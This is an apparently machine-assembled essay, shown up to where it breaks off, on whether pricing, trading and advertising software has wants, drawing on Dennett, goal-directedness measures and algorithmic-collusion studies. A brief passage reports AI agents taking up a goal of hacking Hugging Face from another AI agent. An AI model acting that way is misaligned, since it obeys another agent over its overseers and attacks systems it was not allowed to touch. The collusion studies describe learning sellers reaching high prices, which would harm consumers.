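# Do automated economic systems have wants of their own, or only their owners' wants?

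## The systems, their owners and three questions about wanting

Automated economic systems are computer programs that set prices, trade securities or place advertisements for a firm, usually without a person approving each action. People routinely say that pricing software wants a higher margin or that an ad system wants clicks. Such statements might be convenient shorthand, literally true of the program, or an indirect way of talking about the firm that runs it. The question belongs to the philosophy of mind, but it also matters to competition law, because price-fixing cases depend on what sellers agreed to do, and software now sets many prices.

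UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals* illustrates a real pattern with a made-up example. Walmart and Amazon both sell a pair of headphones for $98, and Walmart raises its price to $109. Amazon could stay at $98 and win the customers who compare prices, but a few hours later it also charges $109. Eunsun Kim, a doctoral candidate at UCLA, recorded the prices of 216 products at large online retailers about every two hours from late November 2024 through June 2025. Amazon raised a price in roughly 10% of cases when it was not responding to a rival, and in more than 30% shortly after a rival's increase. Around 40% of its responses were within about a dollar, or 1%, of the rival's new price. A supplier's price rise that reached both retailers could explain some of this. Kim does not argue that the retailers colluded, and in her model such responses can maximise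 profit without any communication.

Amazon's management wants profit, but it is much less obvious that anyone there wanted to charge $109 for those headphones that afternoon. If a program changed the price, the want might belong to the program, to whoever wrote its rules, or, if it learned them by trial and error, in some sense to the process that trained it. Or perhaps only the company has wants, and the program, like a cash register, has none.

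### What the systems take in, choose and maximise

A pricing algorithm takes in market data and puts out a price. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) lists prices, sales volumes, inventory and customers' responsiveness among the usual inputs, and revenue, profit and market share among the business goals. Small sellers can rent such software for a few dozen euros a month. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) catalogues 185 of these "repricers" from 130 firms, relying on the vendors' descriptions because the code is proprietary. Many follow fixed rules that the seller assembles from a menu, such as staying five euros above the cheapest competitor so long as the price covers cost plus five euros. Others learn by trying out prices, recording what happens and adjusting. In a later count by the same researchers, cited in *Delegate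 Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), 27% of repricing companies reported that their algorithms were self-learning. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), almost any good learning algorithm for prices estimates demand, exploits the estimate by charging the price that looks best, and explores by sometimes charging a different one.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, describes trading systems that decide whether to place an order, when, at what price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The inputs include volatility, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the firm's own risk limits. What the system maximises depends on its job. A market-making program quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, and earns the difference. An execution program splits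 a large order into smaller ones so as to fill it well.

An advertising optimizer chooses which ad a person sees. On Instagram, machine-learning models score each eligible ad on the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this person will take the action the advertiser is paying for, and the quality of the ad. The ad with the highest total score is shown. Software may also set the bid. Under the scheme in Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads*, the advertiser states what an outcome is worth and the system bids on the advertiser's behalf within a budget. An owner, or principal, is the person or firm that deploys an automated system and on whose behalf it acts. That definition is hard to apply here because Meta runs the system, but thousands of advertisers spend their money through it.

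### Objective function, policy and owner's aim

The objective function is the quantity a designer tells a system to maximise. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave each simulated seller a reward in every period equal to (price − unit cost) × quantity sold. The seller's program had to maximise the expected sum of those rewards over time, with each period's reward counting for slightly less than the previous one's, according to a discount factor, δ, below 1. The formula does not refer to rivals or to high prices.

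The policy is the rule the system uses to turn observations into actions. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, writes it as σ(a|s), the probability of choosing action a (a price) in situation s (recent prices). In a learning system, the designer fixes the objective function beforehand, and training produces the policy. Someone can therefore know the objective function without knowing what the policy will be. The sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated arrived at prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had designed or instructed them to collude.

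What the owner wants may match neither of these. In an example from Frick's paper, each period lasts half an hour and the designer sets the discount factor δ at 0.99, which looks patient. Compounded over a year, that factor is of the order of 10⁻⁷⁷, so the algorithm gives next year's profit practically no weight, although a shopkeeper would care about it. Frick's own algorithms avoid the problem by maximising average profit per period. Advertisers can create a similar gap when they choose a campaign's settings. In Meta's *Bidding overview*, a campaign whose stated objective is app installs may have "reach" as its optimization goal, so the system looks for many different viewers, whether or not they are likely to install anything. Some of the repricers that Calzolari and Hanspach describe let the seller switch between maximising turnover and maximising profit per unit. A seller who picks turnover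 to clear a warehouse may still ultimately care about profit.

An owner's aims can also be vague, change from week to week, and include avoiding legal trouble. The objective function reflects none of this unless someone writes it in.

### Two shops

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose two shops sell the same product. In each round, both choose a high or low price at the same time and earn the following profits.

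| | Other shop high | Other shop low |
|---|---|---|
| **This shop high** | 10 each | this shop 3, other shop 13 |
| **This shop low** | this shop 13, other shop 3 | 6 each |

In a single round, if the other shop's price is high, a shop earns 13 with a low price and 10 with a high one. If the other shop's price is low, it earns 6 with a low price and 3 with a high one. A low price is better either way, so both shops choose it and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both prices were high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a repeated version of it underlies most of the theory of algorithmic collusion. Wu and Zeevi point out that this theory generally leaves out the random noise in real demand. The two-shop example leaves it out too.

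The low price here is the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone in a single round. Tacit collusion means keeping prices above that level without an agreement between the sellers. Many economists define collusion more narrowly. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, reserves the word for strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price up and punish it for cutting. The narrower definition has some merit, because high prices can have other causes. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a proof by Natalie Collina and colleagues that prices can stay high even when one seller never reacts to the other, and so cannot threaten it.

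Researchers measure how far sellers have got with a collusion index, Δ. In the version that Calvano and colleagues use,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Monopoly profit is what each shop would earn if one owner ran both and maximised their total profit. Here, both would charge the high price and earn 10 each. If the shops average 9, then Δ = (9 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.75, so they have captured three quarters of the possible gain from not competing. Three rounds of high prices followed by one of low prices would produce that average. If the shops instead took turns undercutting each other, each would average 8 and Δ would be 0.5, with a low price on offer in every round. The index measures outcomes, not how the sellers reached them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses average prices instead of profits in the same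 formula. The two versions can give different results for the same market because profit barely changes near the monopoly price, so a seller charging somewhat less may already earn nearly the full monopoly profit.

If one shop matches, it charges in every round whatever the other shop charged in the round before. Starting from low prices, the rival can raise its own price and earn 3 instead of 6 for one round, then 10 instead of 6 in every later round once the matching shop follows. The matching shop gives up profit by following, since it would have earned 13 a round by staying low while the rival stayed high. This is a simplified version of the headphones case. Matching also discourages undercutting. A rival that cuts its price for one round from a shared high price gains 3, then loses 7 in the next round, when the matching shop is low and the rival has gone back up. The cut pays only if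 the rival discounts the future steeply enough that 7δ is less than 3, or δ is below about 0.43.

Three quite different programs could run the matching shop. One is a fixed, one-line script that copies the rival's last price. It has a policy but no objective function, so if anyone is maximising anything, it is the owner who chose the script.

Another version learns from its own profits by a method called Q-learning, the one that Calvano and colleagues used. The program keeps a table with an entry for each price in each situation. With two prices and a memory of one round there are four situations and eight entries (Calvano and colleagues, with 15 possible prices, needed 3,375). Each entry estimates the profit, present and discounted future, that follows from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program revises the entry it has just used:

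new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just earned + δ × best entry in the new situation),

where α, the learning rate, sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Usually the program charges the price with the highest entry, and now and then it picks one at random. Suppose that after many thousands of rounds the highest entries happen to be "high" whenever the rival was last high and "low" whenever it was last low. The program then matches, though nobody wrote a matching rule. Kim found something close to this in simulations. When she gave one of two Q-learning retailers a larger share of shoppers at equal prices and a more reliable ability to respond, it matched the other's price rises more than 80% of the time, against about 15% when neither had an advantage.

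The remaining version is a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The owner gives it the record of past prices and profits with an instruction to maximise profit, and it returns a price. The profit goal is written in the instructions, and no table of profits shaped the model's policy. That policy came mostly from training that another company did before the shop used the model.

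The three programs could produce identical price records over a series of ordinary rounds. Anyone who thinks one of them wants the high price and another does not must find the difference elsewhere.

### What the question asks

A want (a goal or desire) is a state directed at an outcome, and together with beliefs it explains action. A shopkeeper wants more profit, believes that matching will bring it, and so installs the script. An intention is narrower than a want because it is a commitment to bring about a particular result. People want many things they never commit to, including things that cannot all happen together.

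Harrington's paper opens with a story in which what the software does differs from what its owners intended. Two competing managers each install learning software that neither understands, unaware that the other has done the same. Profits at first seem slightly lower, then prices and profits climb, and both managers, pleased, keep the software. Each wanted more profit, but neither had committed to keeping prices up together with a rival, which is roughly what courts look for when they ask about a "meeting of minds".

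Even when wants are separated from intentions, "does the software want the higher price?" combines three questions. The first is whether describing the program as wanting high prices helps anyone predict what it will do. The second is whether the description is true, so that the program has the want in whatever sense having one requires. The third is who should be held responsible for the price. The answers can differ. "It wants to match the other shop" perfectly predicts what the fixed script will do, but hardly anyone would conclude that a one-line script has desires. An employee does have desires, and an employer can still be liable for what the employee does at work.

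Regulators already treat responsibility as separate from the question of wanting. ESMA defines an algorithmic trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective", which sounds much like wanting something. Yet under the same document, an investment firm is fully and solely responsible for meeting the trading rules, even when it bought the algorithm from someone else. ESMA can assign that responsibility without a theory of what goes on inside the program. Responsibility is less settled for pricing algorithms. The OECD reports that in some jurisdictions, firms' accountability for what autonomous algorithms do remains largely unresolved for lack of precedent.

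There are three competing views on how the questions connect. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has particular beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On the dispositional view, to want something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think or feel, in certain ways across a range of situations, including ones that never arise. Under principal attribution, the wants or intentions behind an automated act belong to the people or firms that deploy the system.

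## The intentional stance: wants as what best predicts behaviour

Dennett treats the question of what a system wants as a question about prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means finding out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance skips the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at where the alarm is set, without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if the clock is broken or, in Dennett's example, has been pumped full of liquid helium, and then only physics will help.

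A predictor who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, then predicts that it will act to further those wants in the light of those beliefs. Dennett's rules of thumb are that an agent believes the truths that bear on its interests and that it has been able to learn from experience, and that it wants the basic things such an agent ought to want (for people, survival, food, comfort and so on). It also wants whatever it believes to be the best means to them. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that assumption when the agent falls short.

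We can predict that a chess computer will not take its opponent's knight by assuming that it knows this would lose a rook and that it wants to keep the rook. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so the intentional stance rules out most moves even when it cannot identify the exact one. Similarly, nobody can use the stance to predict a stock trader's every purchase, but one can be very confident that a particular trader will not buy utilities today.

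The two shops from the previous section make a less tidy example. Suppose that the rival has just charged the high price. The program has that price among its inputs, so it ought to believe that the rival charged it. Its owner installed it to make money, so it ought to want profit. But this belief and this want are not enough to predict what the program will charge. If it believes that the rival will keep its price high whatever happens, it should charge the low price. If it believes that the rival will match a price cut, it should charge the high price, unless it discounts the future steeply. Saying that the program wants profit therefore predicts very little unless the observer also specifies how the program believes the rival will respond.

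Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance really does have beliefs and desires, and that having a particular desire is nothing more than being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes it. The definition does not require neurons or a particular origin, so software can meet it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, relies on the stance to argue that the old reflex of denying software any goals and attributing them all to its operator is right about calculators and compilers but increasingly wrong about AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after getting it from another AI agent, not from a person. Pricing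 software is a harder case for Levine's argument, since a person nearly always chose profit as the target.

### Are the wants real?

Dennett holds that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective matter. He is responding to the objection that if a want exists only because observers find it convenient to suppose so, it looks like a useful fiction that a cleverer observer might not need. He imagines Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street by tracking subatomic particles, including the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. Unless they also see that the broker has decided to buy the shares, they miss the fact that countless other movements, or another broker's movements, would have affected the market in the same way.

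Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact with a test from information theory. By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a verbatim copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, sending a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits.

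The test works on prices too. Suppose someone already knows the rival's prices over 100 rounds and needs a record of the shop's. If each price is either high or low, listing them takes 100 bits. If the shop copied the rival's last price in all but ten rounds, specifying those ten takes about 44 bits, and stating the rule takes a few more. The rule shortens the record, so matching is a real pattern in those prices.

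A real pattern need not be a want, so Dennett gives an example in which the efficient description mentions goals. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, a configuration of about 10¹³ cells could compute anything a computer can, including chess moves. An observer could predict its next move with certainty by applying the rule to every cell for a few hundred thousand generations, or could work out its best move and expect that one. The second method sometimes fails, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

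Dennett calls this position mild realism, and it requires less of a system than some other philosophers' positions do. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are structures in the head, so he would expect to find the pattern again inside the system. Dennett thinks that a system under pressure to perform well can settle into a sensible rule without the rule being written anywhere inside it. The Q-learning shop is a small example, since no entry in its table is an instruction to match.

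Others sympathetic to Dennett want an account that depends less on the interpreter. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find an account too "interpretivist" if it makes agency depend on what an interpreter can usefully predict, and prefers to treat explanatory usefulness as good evidence of agency. Millhouse (2021) keeps the patterns but holds that a system properly instantiates one only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into it. That would exclude any want that an interpreter can read into a system only through a long, custom translation.

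### The thermostat objection

The intentional stance also works on thermostats, as Dennett accepts. We can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the right temperature. This seems like a reason to reject the view, since a notion of wanting that covers thermostats doesn't much help us decide whether pricing software wants anything. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), some versions of pure interpretationism, the family of views closest to Dennett's, might even attribute beliefs and desires to thermometers.

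Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern adds no predictive power. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But people already knew that it would do nothing, and they chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* develops this kind of reply into a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. It is hard to believe that any single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours and no others, but saying that the animal wants food does. By that standard a thermostat has no wants, because one mechanical explanation accounts for everything it does.

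Dennett is more relaxed about thermostats. He puts them at the bottom of a scale with people at the top and no sharp dividing line in between. A simple thermostat has no concept of heat, since the same mechanism, connected to other equipment, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it eyes and ears, taught it some geography and let it buy its own fuel, it could do fewer and fewer other jobs without internal changes, until in practice only one interpretation of its states was left. The one-line pricing script is near the bottom of this scale, because it would copy a rival's opening hours just as well as its prices.

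The script also fails the stricter test. The design description "charge what the rival charged last" is enough to predict every price exactly. Saying that the script wants to match the rival only restates this, and saying that it wants profit is worse, because an observer might then expect an undercut that the script will never make.

The learner is harder to judge. Once its table has settled on matching and training has stopped, the one-line description covers it as well. But if training continues while costs rise, shoppers become less loyal or the rival stops responding, the learner's prices will tend to change. An observer can roughly predict the direction from "it wants profit" but not from "it copies the rival". But the formula for updating the table is a single mechanical explanation of all these changes. Someone with the code, the table, the market data and a record of the random choices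 could calculate every price. Dennett could compare this person to the Martians, who calculate everything and still overlook a pattern. That comparison is fair for the 3,375 entries that Calvano and colleagues needed, but a stretch for eight. Knowing that each seller maximises its own profit also doesn't settle what interests competition authorities, which is whether the sellers will compete or arrive at the high prices that Calvano and colleagues found.

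### Agents and devices

Comparing an intentional description with a mechanical one need not be a matter of taste. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer begins with even odds on two hypotheses. Either the system is a device, which the observer describes by a mapping from inputs to outputs, or it is an agent, which the observer describes by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis gives the observed behaviour some probability, averaged over many possible devices or many possible goals, and Bayes' rule then gives

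P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The experiments compared two explanations for how a triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be an agent with one of the balloons as its goal, or a device that reacted only to its own last move and the cell in front of it. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. The odds still favoured an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was so hard to reach by reacting to nearby cells. When the triangle followed the walls, the odds strongly favoured a device. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicted its path better than any of the four goals, so there was no need to say that it wanted to avoid walls.

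Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance can also suit an entirely reactive system. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. A pricing program with a large table or a neural network may resemble AlphaGo in this respect, while the matching script resembles the thermostat. If matching is not on the list of possible goals, the script will probably be classified as a device. If it is on the list, neither description has much advantage.

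### Scoring a candidate goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system's goal-directedness instead of classing the system as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than chance a hypothesised goal predicts the system's behaviour.

To calculate it, an observer first writes the candidate goal as a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number. The next job is to say how a system with that goal would behave. It would be too strict to demand perfect pursuit, so MacDermott and colleagues use "soft-optimal" policies, which choose better actions more often. For a single decision, the probability of action d in situation s is

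π(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from that action in that situation, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β, the rationality parameter, says how consistently the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action almost every time. Among all the policies that are equally successful at a goal, the soft-optimal one is the most random, so it builds in no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. For a series of decisions, the formula uses the value of an action's later consequences as well.

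The observer then picks the β that predicts the system's actual behaviour best, and compares those predictions with random guessing:

MEG = average of [log π(action taken) − log(1 / number of options)].

The logarithms are natural ones, and a system that makes several decisions gets the sum of their scores.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate goal gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With β set to log 2, the soft-optimal mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability this predicts for the mouse's choice is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing between two options gets log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so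 the first term is 0 and the score is 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score has several desirable properties. Doubling every utility does not change it. A system scores 0 if it chooses at random or cannot affect the outcome in question. Easier goals also tend to earn lower scores. In a gridworld with a cliff, the best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8, while the best policy for a target three squares long scored 16.8. More policies do well on the easier task, so success at it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at anything. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a sign to the score would fix this, but they leave it out for simplicity.

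### What the matching shop scores

Suppose the rival's last price was equally likely to be high or low, and the shop copies it 90% of the time. The first candidate goal, "match the rival", has a utility of 1 for matching and 0 for not matching. The soft-optimal policy matches with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), which is 0.9 when β is log 9, or about 2.2. The average log probability of the predictions is then 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325. Adding log 2, or 0.693, gives a score of about 0.37.

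That is 0.53 bits, so knowing the goal saves about half a bit on each price. Over 100 rounds it saves 53 of the 100 bits needed for a verbatim record, which is close to the saving in the compression example above. MEG in effect measures how much of a real pattern a goal captures, except that it doesn't count the bits needed to state the goal.

Now take the goal "most profit this round, if the rival repeats its price". The low price earns 3 more whatever the rival charges, so a soft-optimal seller with this goal charges it equally often in both situations. The shop charges low 10% of the time after a high price and 90% of the time after a low one, which comes to half the time overall. No fixed frequency of low prices predicts that better than a coin toss. The best β is 0, and so is the score. (If the gain from undercutting were larger in one situation than in the other, the score would be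 slightly above 0.)

"Charge the high price" does no better. It also predicts the same frequency whatever the rival did, and the shop charges the high price exactly half the time. The measure therefore doesn't support calling this shop greedy for high prices.

| Candidate goal | Shop that matches 90% of the time | Script that always matches |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rival | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Differ from the rival | 0.37 | 0.69 |
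| Most profit this round, if the rival repeats its price | 0 | 0 |
| Charge the high price | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the mouse that avoids cheese again. With a sign added, its scores would be −0.37 and −0.69.

In the right-hand column, the fixed script gets the same 0.69 as the perfect mouse, even though it has no objective function and learns nothing. This is because any rule that always gives the same answer in the same situation, however pointless, will look perfectly goal-directed if its goal is defined as doing what the rule does. A script that charged the high price whenever the rival's price ended in an odd digit would also get a perfect score. This is the same triviality problem as in the lectern example.

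MacDermott and colleagues suggest two ways round this problem. The first is to consider only goals about the state of the world, excluding the system's own actions. That works well for a mouse, whose movements are easy to tell apart from the cheese, but less well for a seller, whose action is a price and whose world consists largely of prices. If the rival repeats its price, "both shops charge the same" counts as a goal about the state of the market, and the script scores 0.69 again. The second is to penalise complicated utility functions. This would lower the score of the script with the odd digits, or of one with a long table of arbitrary responses, but it would hardly affect the price-matching script, because "match the rival" is about as simple as a goal can be.

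Neither remedy provides the comparison with a mechanical description that the reply to the thermostat objection requires. MEG only compares a goal with random choice, so a score of 0.69 just shows that the script does not set prices at random. Orseau and colleagues' test is cruder in other ways, but it does include a comparison with a mechanical description. As a precaution, MEG users could reasonably also check how well the best simple input-output rule predicts the same behaviour. That rule predicts the script's behaviour perfectly, so attributing a want to the script cannot improve the prediction.

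### Whether any such measure can be objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Part of their argument is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece or any piece, to eat it now or claim it for later, or to stop being hungry. In general, it is hard to tell from behaviour whether a system has a goal made up of several conditions or the same goal with another condition added. Pricing programs raise the same difficulty. A retailer's program that moves to within a dollar of a rival's new price may be aiming at that price, at any price within 1% of it, at the same rank in a list of search results, or at not losing customers. Over an ordinary week, these goals may predict nearly the same prices and get nearly the same scores.

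MEG models a single decision-maker in an environment that follows fixed probabilities, which makes it hard to apply to several agents at once. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each able to smell the cheese and watch the other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell before it can choose its best move. The causal diagram then contains loops, which the standard calculation does not allow. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but these require assumptions about whether the players cooperate and how much they know, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

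This second point weakens the shop example more than the first. To calculate the scores above, the observer treated the rival's last price as a coin toss and, for the profit goal, assumed that the rival would repeat it. Collusion depends on how sellers respond to each other, so those assumptions left out most of what makes price matching interesting. If the observer assumed instead that the rival punishes undercutting, different prices would best serve a goal of profit over many rounds, and that goal's score could be quite different even though the shop's behaviour was the same.

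Some of their other arguments are weaker. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any strategy. MEG gives this mouse 0, even if it badly wants cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal and does not show that there is none, which seems right for this mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, since the networks only sorted points into groups and pursued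 nothing over time, and another method might identify the task where this classifier failed. The Q-learning shop doesn't need a classifier, because the formula that updates its table explicitly includes profit.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put systems into realistic simulations with other agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges under different conditions, without first deciding what the goals are. Research on algorithmic pricing already works roughly this way. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using goal-directedness scores as practical tools, provided researchers state the assumptions behind them.

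A defender of Dennett can accept most of this. Dennett already allows for rival interpretations in *Real Patterns*, where two observers, Brown and Jones, attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman, Ella. Each predicts her behaviour well and puts the failures down to noise. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself, and being right about that would not show that an observer's overall interpretation was true. Dennett concludes that the same behaviour can contain two different and equally real patterns, with no deeper fact to decide between them. If so, there may be no answer to whether a program wants the rival's exact price or any price within 1% of it, and the defender need not see that as a problem.

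The defender should hold that the result can be objective even though observers choose the description. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, but such a relation can be a matter of fact. To borrow Dennett's comparison, a nautical chart of the Maine coast will get a sailor past the rocks there and a road map of Kansas will not, whoever is sailing. Once an observer has fixed the candidate goal, the options and the assumptions about the rival, anybody can check the shop's 0.37. Some interpretations also fail, as "charge the high price" did.

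Better measurement of the same behaviour will not remove a further limit. Levine notes that, without extra assumptions, it is impossible even in principle to recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour. The matching shop might want long-run profit and expect its rival to punish any undercut, or it might want only to charge the same as its rival and expect nothing in particular. As long as the rival goes on punishing undercuts, both interpretations can predict the same prices. If the rival stopped, a profit-seeker that noticed would start to undercut it, while a program that wanted only to match would keep matching. The adaptation test checks for this kind of difference by examining whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

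## The dispositional view: wants as what a system would do if things changed

Two pricing programs can charge identical prices all year and still differ in what they would have charged if their rival had behaved differently. On the dispositional view, wants are dispositions of this kind to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. Fragility is also a disposition. A fragile glass would break if someone dropped it, and it is fragile even if nobody ever does.

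### Why belief and desire come as a pair

*AI Wellbeing* quotes an influential definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1984). Someone desires that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about in a world where their beliefs were true. Someone believes that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires in a world where P and their other beliefs were true.

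The definitions of belief and desire refer to each other because an action on its own reveals neither. A shopkeeper who cuts a price may want more customers and believe that shoppers compare prices. Another may want to close down by the end of the month and believe that a low price will clear the shelves. A dispositionalist must therefore find beliefs and desires that together fit everything the person is disposed to do. Considering more situations narrows the possibilities. If the shopkeeper would raise the price again on learning that shoppers never compare prices, that is evidence of wanting more customers.

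Bringing in beliefs also helps to exclude tics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) considers a simpler theory that an organism desires whatever it is disposed to bring about by acting. That theory implies that people who stutter want to stutter. By the same reasoning, a pricing program with a bug that drops the last digit, so that $109 headphones sell for $10, would want to undercharge. A more careful theory requires a disposition to take whatever actions the organism believes will bring about the result. The buggy program doesn't meet this requirement, because it has only one way of undercharging and would not look for another if someone fixed the bug.

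Some odd cases remain a problem for the dispositional view. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and who becomes more likely to serve that way because of the belief. The player is disposed to do what they expect to cause a double fault, but they don't want one. Some philosophers respond that a desire must have the function of producing an action, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and not just a tendency to produce it.

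### Behaviour, thought and feeling

Dispositionalists disagree about which dispositions count. On the narrow version, only dispositions to behave and to think, including planning and paying attention, matter, which sets a low bar for software. According to *AI Wellbeing*, on Stalnaker's theory even a simple reinforcement-learning system, one that learns from rewards, could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. The Q-learning shop could meet that condition while it is still learning, since its prices tend to move in a profitable direction when costs or customers change. The fixed script is disposed to match the rival's price, but it would do nothing else to bring about a match.

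The wide version adds dispositions to feel. Schwitzgebel defended it for belief in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) and sketches the same account of desire in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024). A parent who wants a daughter to do well in school is disposed to encourage her and not to interrupt her homework. The parent is also disposed to feel pleased at her successes and anxious if she stops working, to plan ways of helping, and to reject incompatible desires, such as wanting her to drop out. Having the desire means fitting this profile closely enough, much as being an extravert means fitting a profile of enjoying parties and making friends easily.

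People fit such profiles imperfectly, so whether someone wants something sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. A dieter looking at a chocolate cake feels the urge to eat it, and perhaps reaches for it, but also sincerely resolves not to and turns away. Schwitzgebel would rather just describe this mixture of dispositions than say that the dieter has two conflicting desires, as one might just describe a person as outgoing at work and shy at parties.

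A pricing program without feelings could be an in-between case of wanting at best. It would start charging more if that became profitable, but a bad week never disappoints it. Its dispositions to think are also limited, because it makes no plans in any ordinary sense and has no other desires that could conflict with this one. A language model that writes out a pricing plan and revises it when sales fall has more of the dispositions that make up a want.

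On the hedonic theory of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case and displeasure in its seeming not to be. Galen Strawson supports this theory by imagining beings who can feel but cannot act. They seem to want the things that would please them, although theories that define desire by action cannot count this as wanting. If pricing programs feel nothing, then on the hedonic theory they want nothing, however profitably they set prices.

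There are good reasons to doubt that wanting requires pleasure. A person might act from duty and take no pleasure in it. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that if we met an advanced alien species, we could plausibly know that its members had desires before we knew whether they were conscious. And if pleasure normally comes from getting what one wants, the desire can hardly be the pleasure itself.

The narrow version is enough for predicting prices, because a feeling that never affected a price would make no difference to customers, though it would bear on whether anything matters to the program. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, since a compulsion can produce the disposition without the attraction. The claim that a learning program wants profit is plausible if wanting means being disposed to get it, but much harder to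 support if wanting means being genuinely attracted to it.

### Where the view parts from Dennett's

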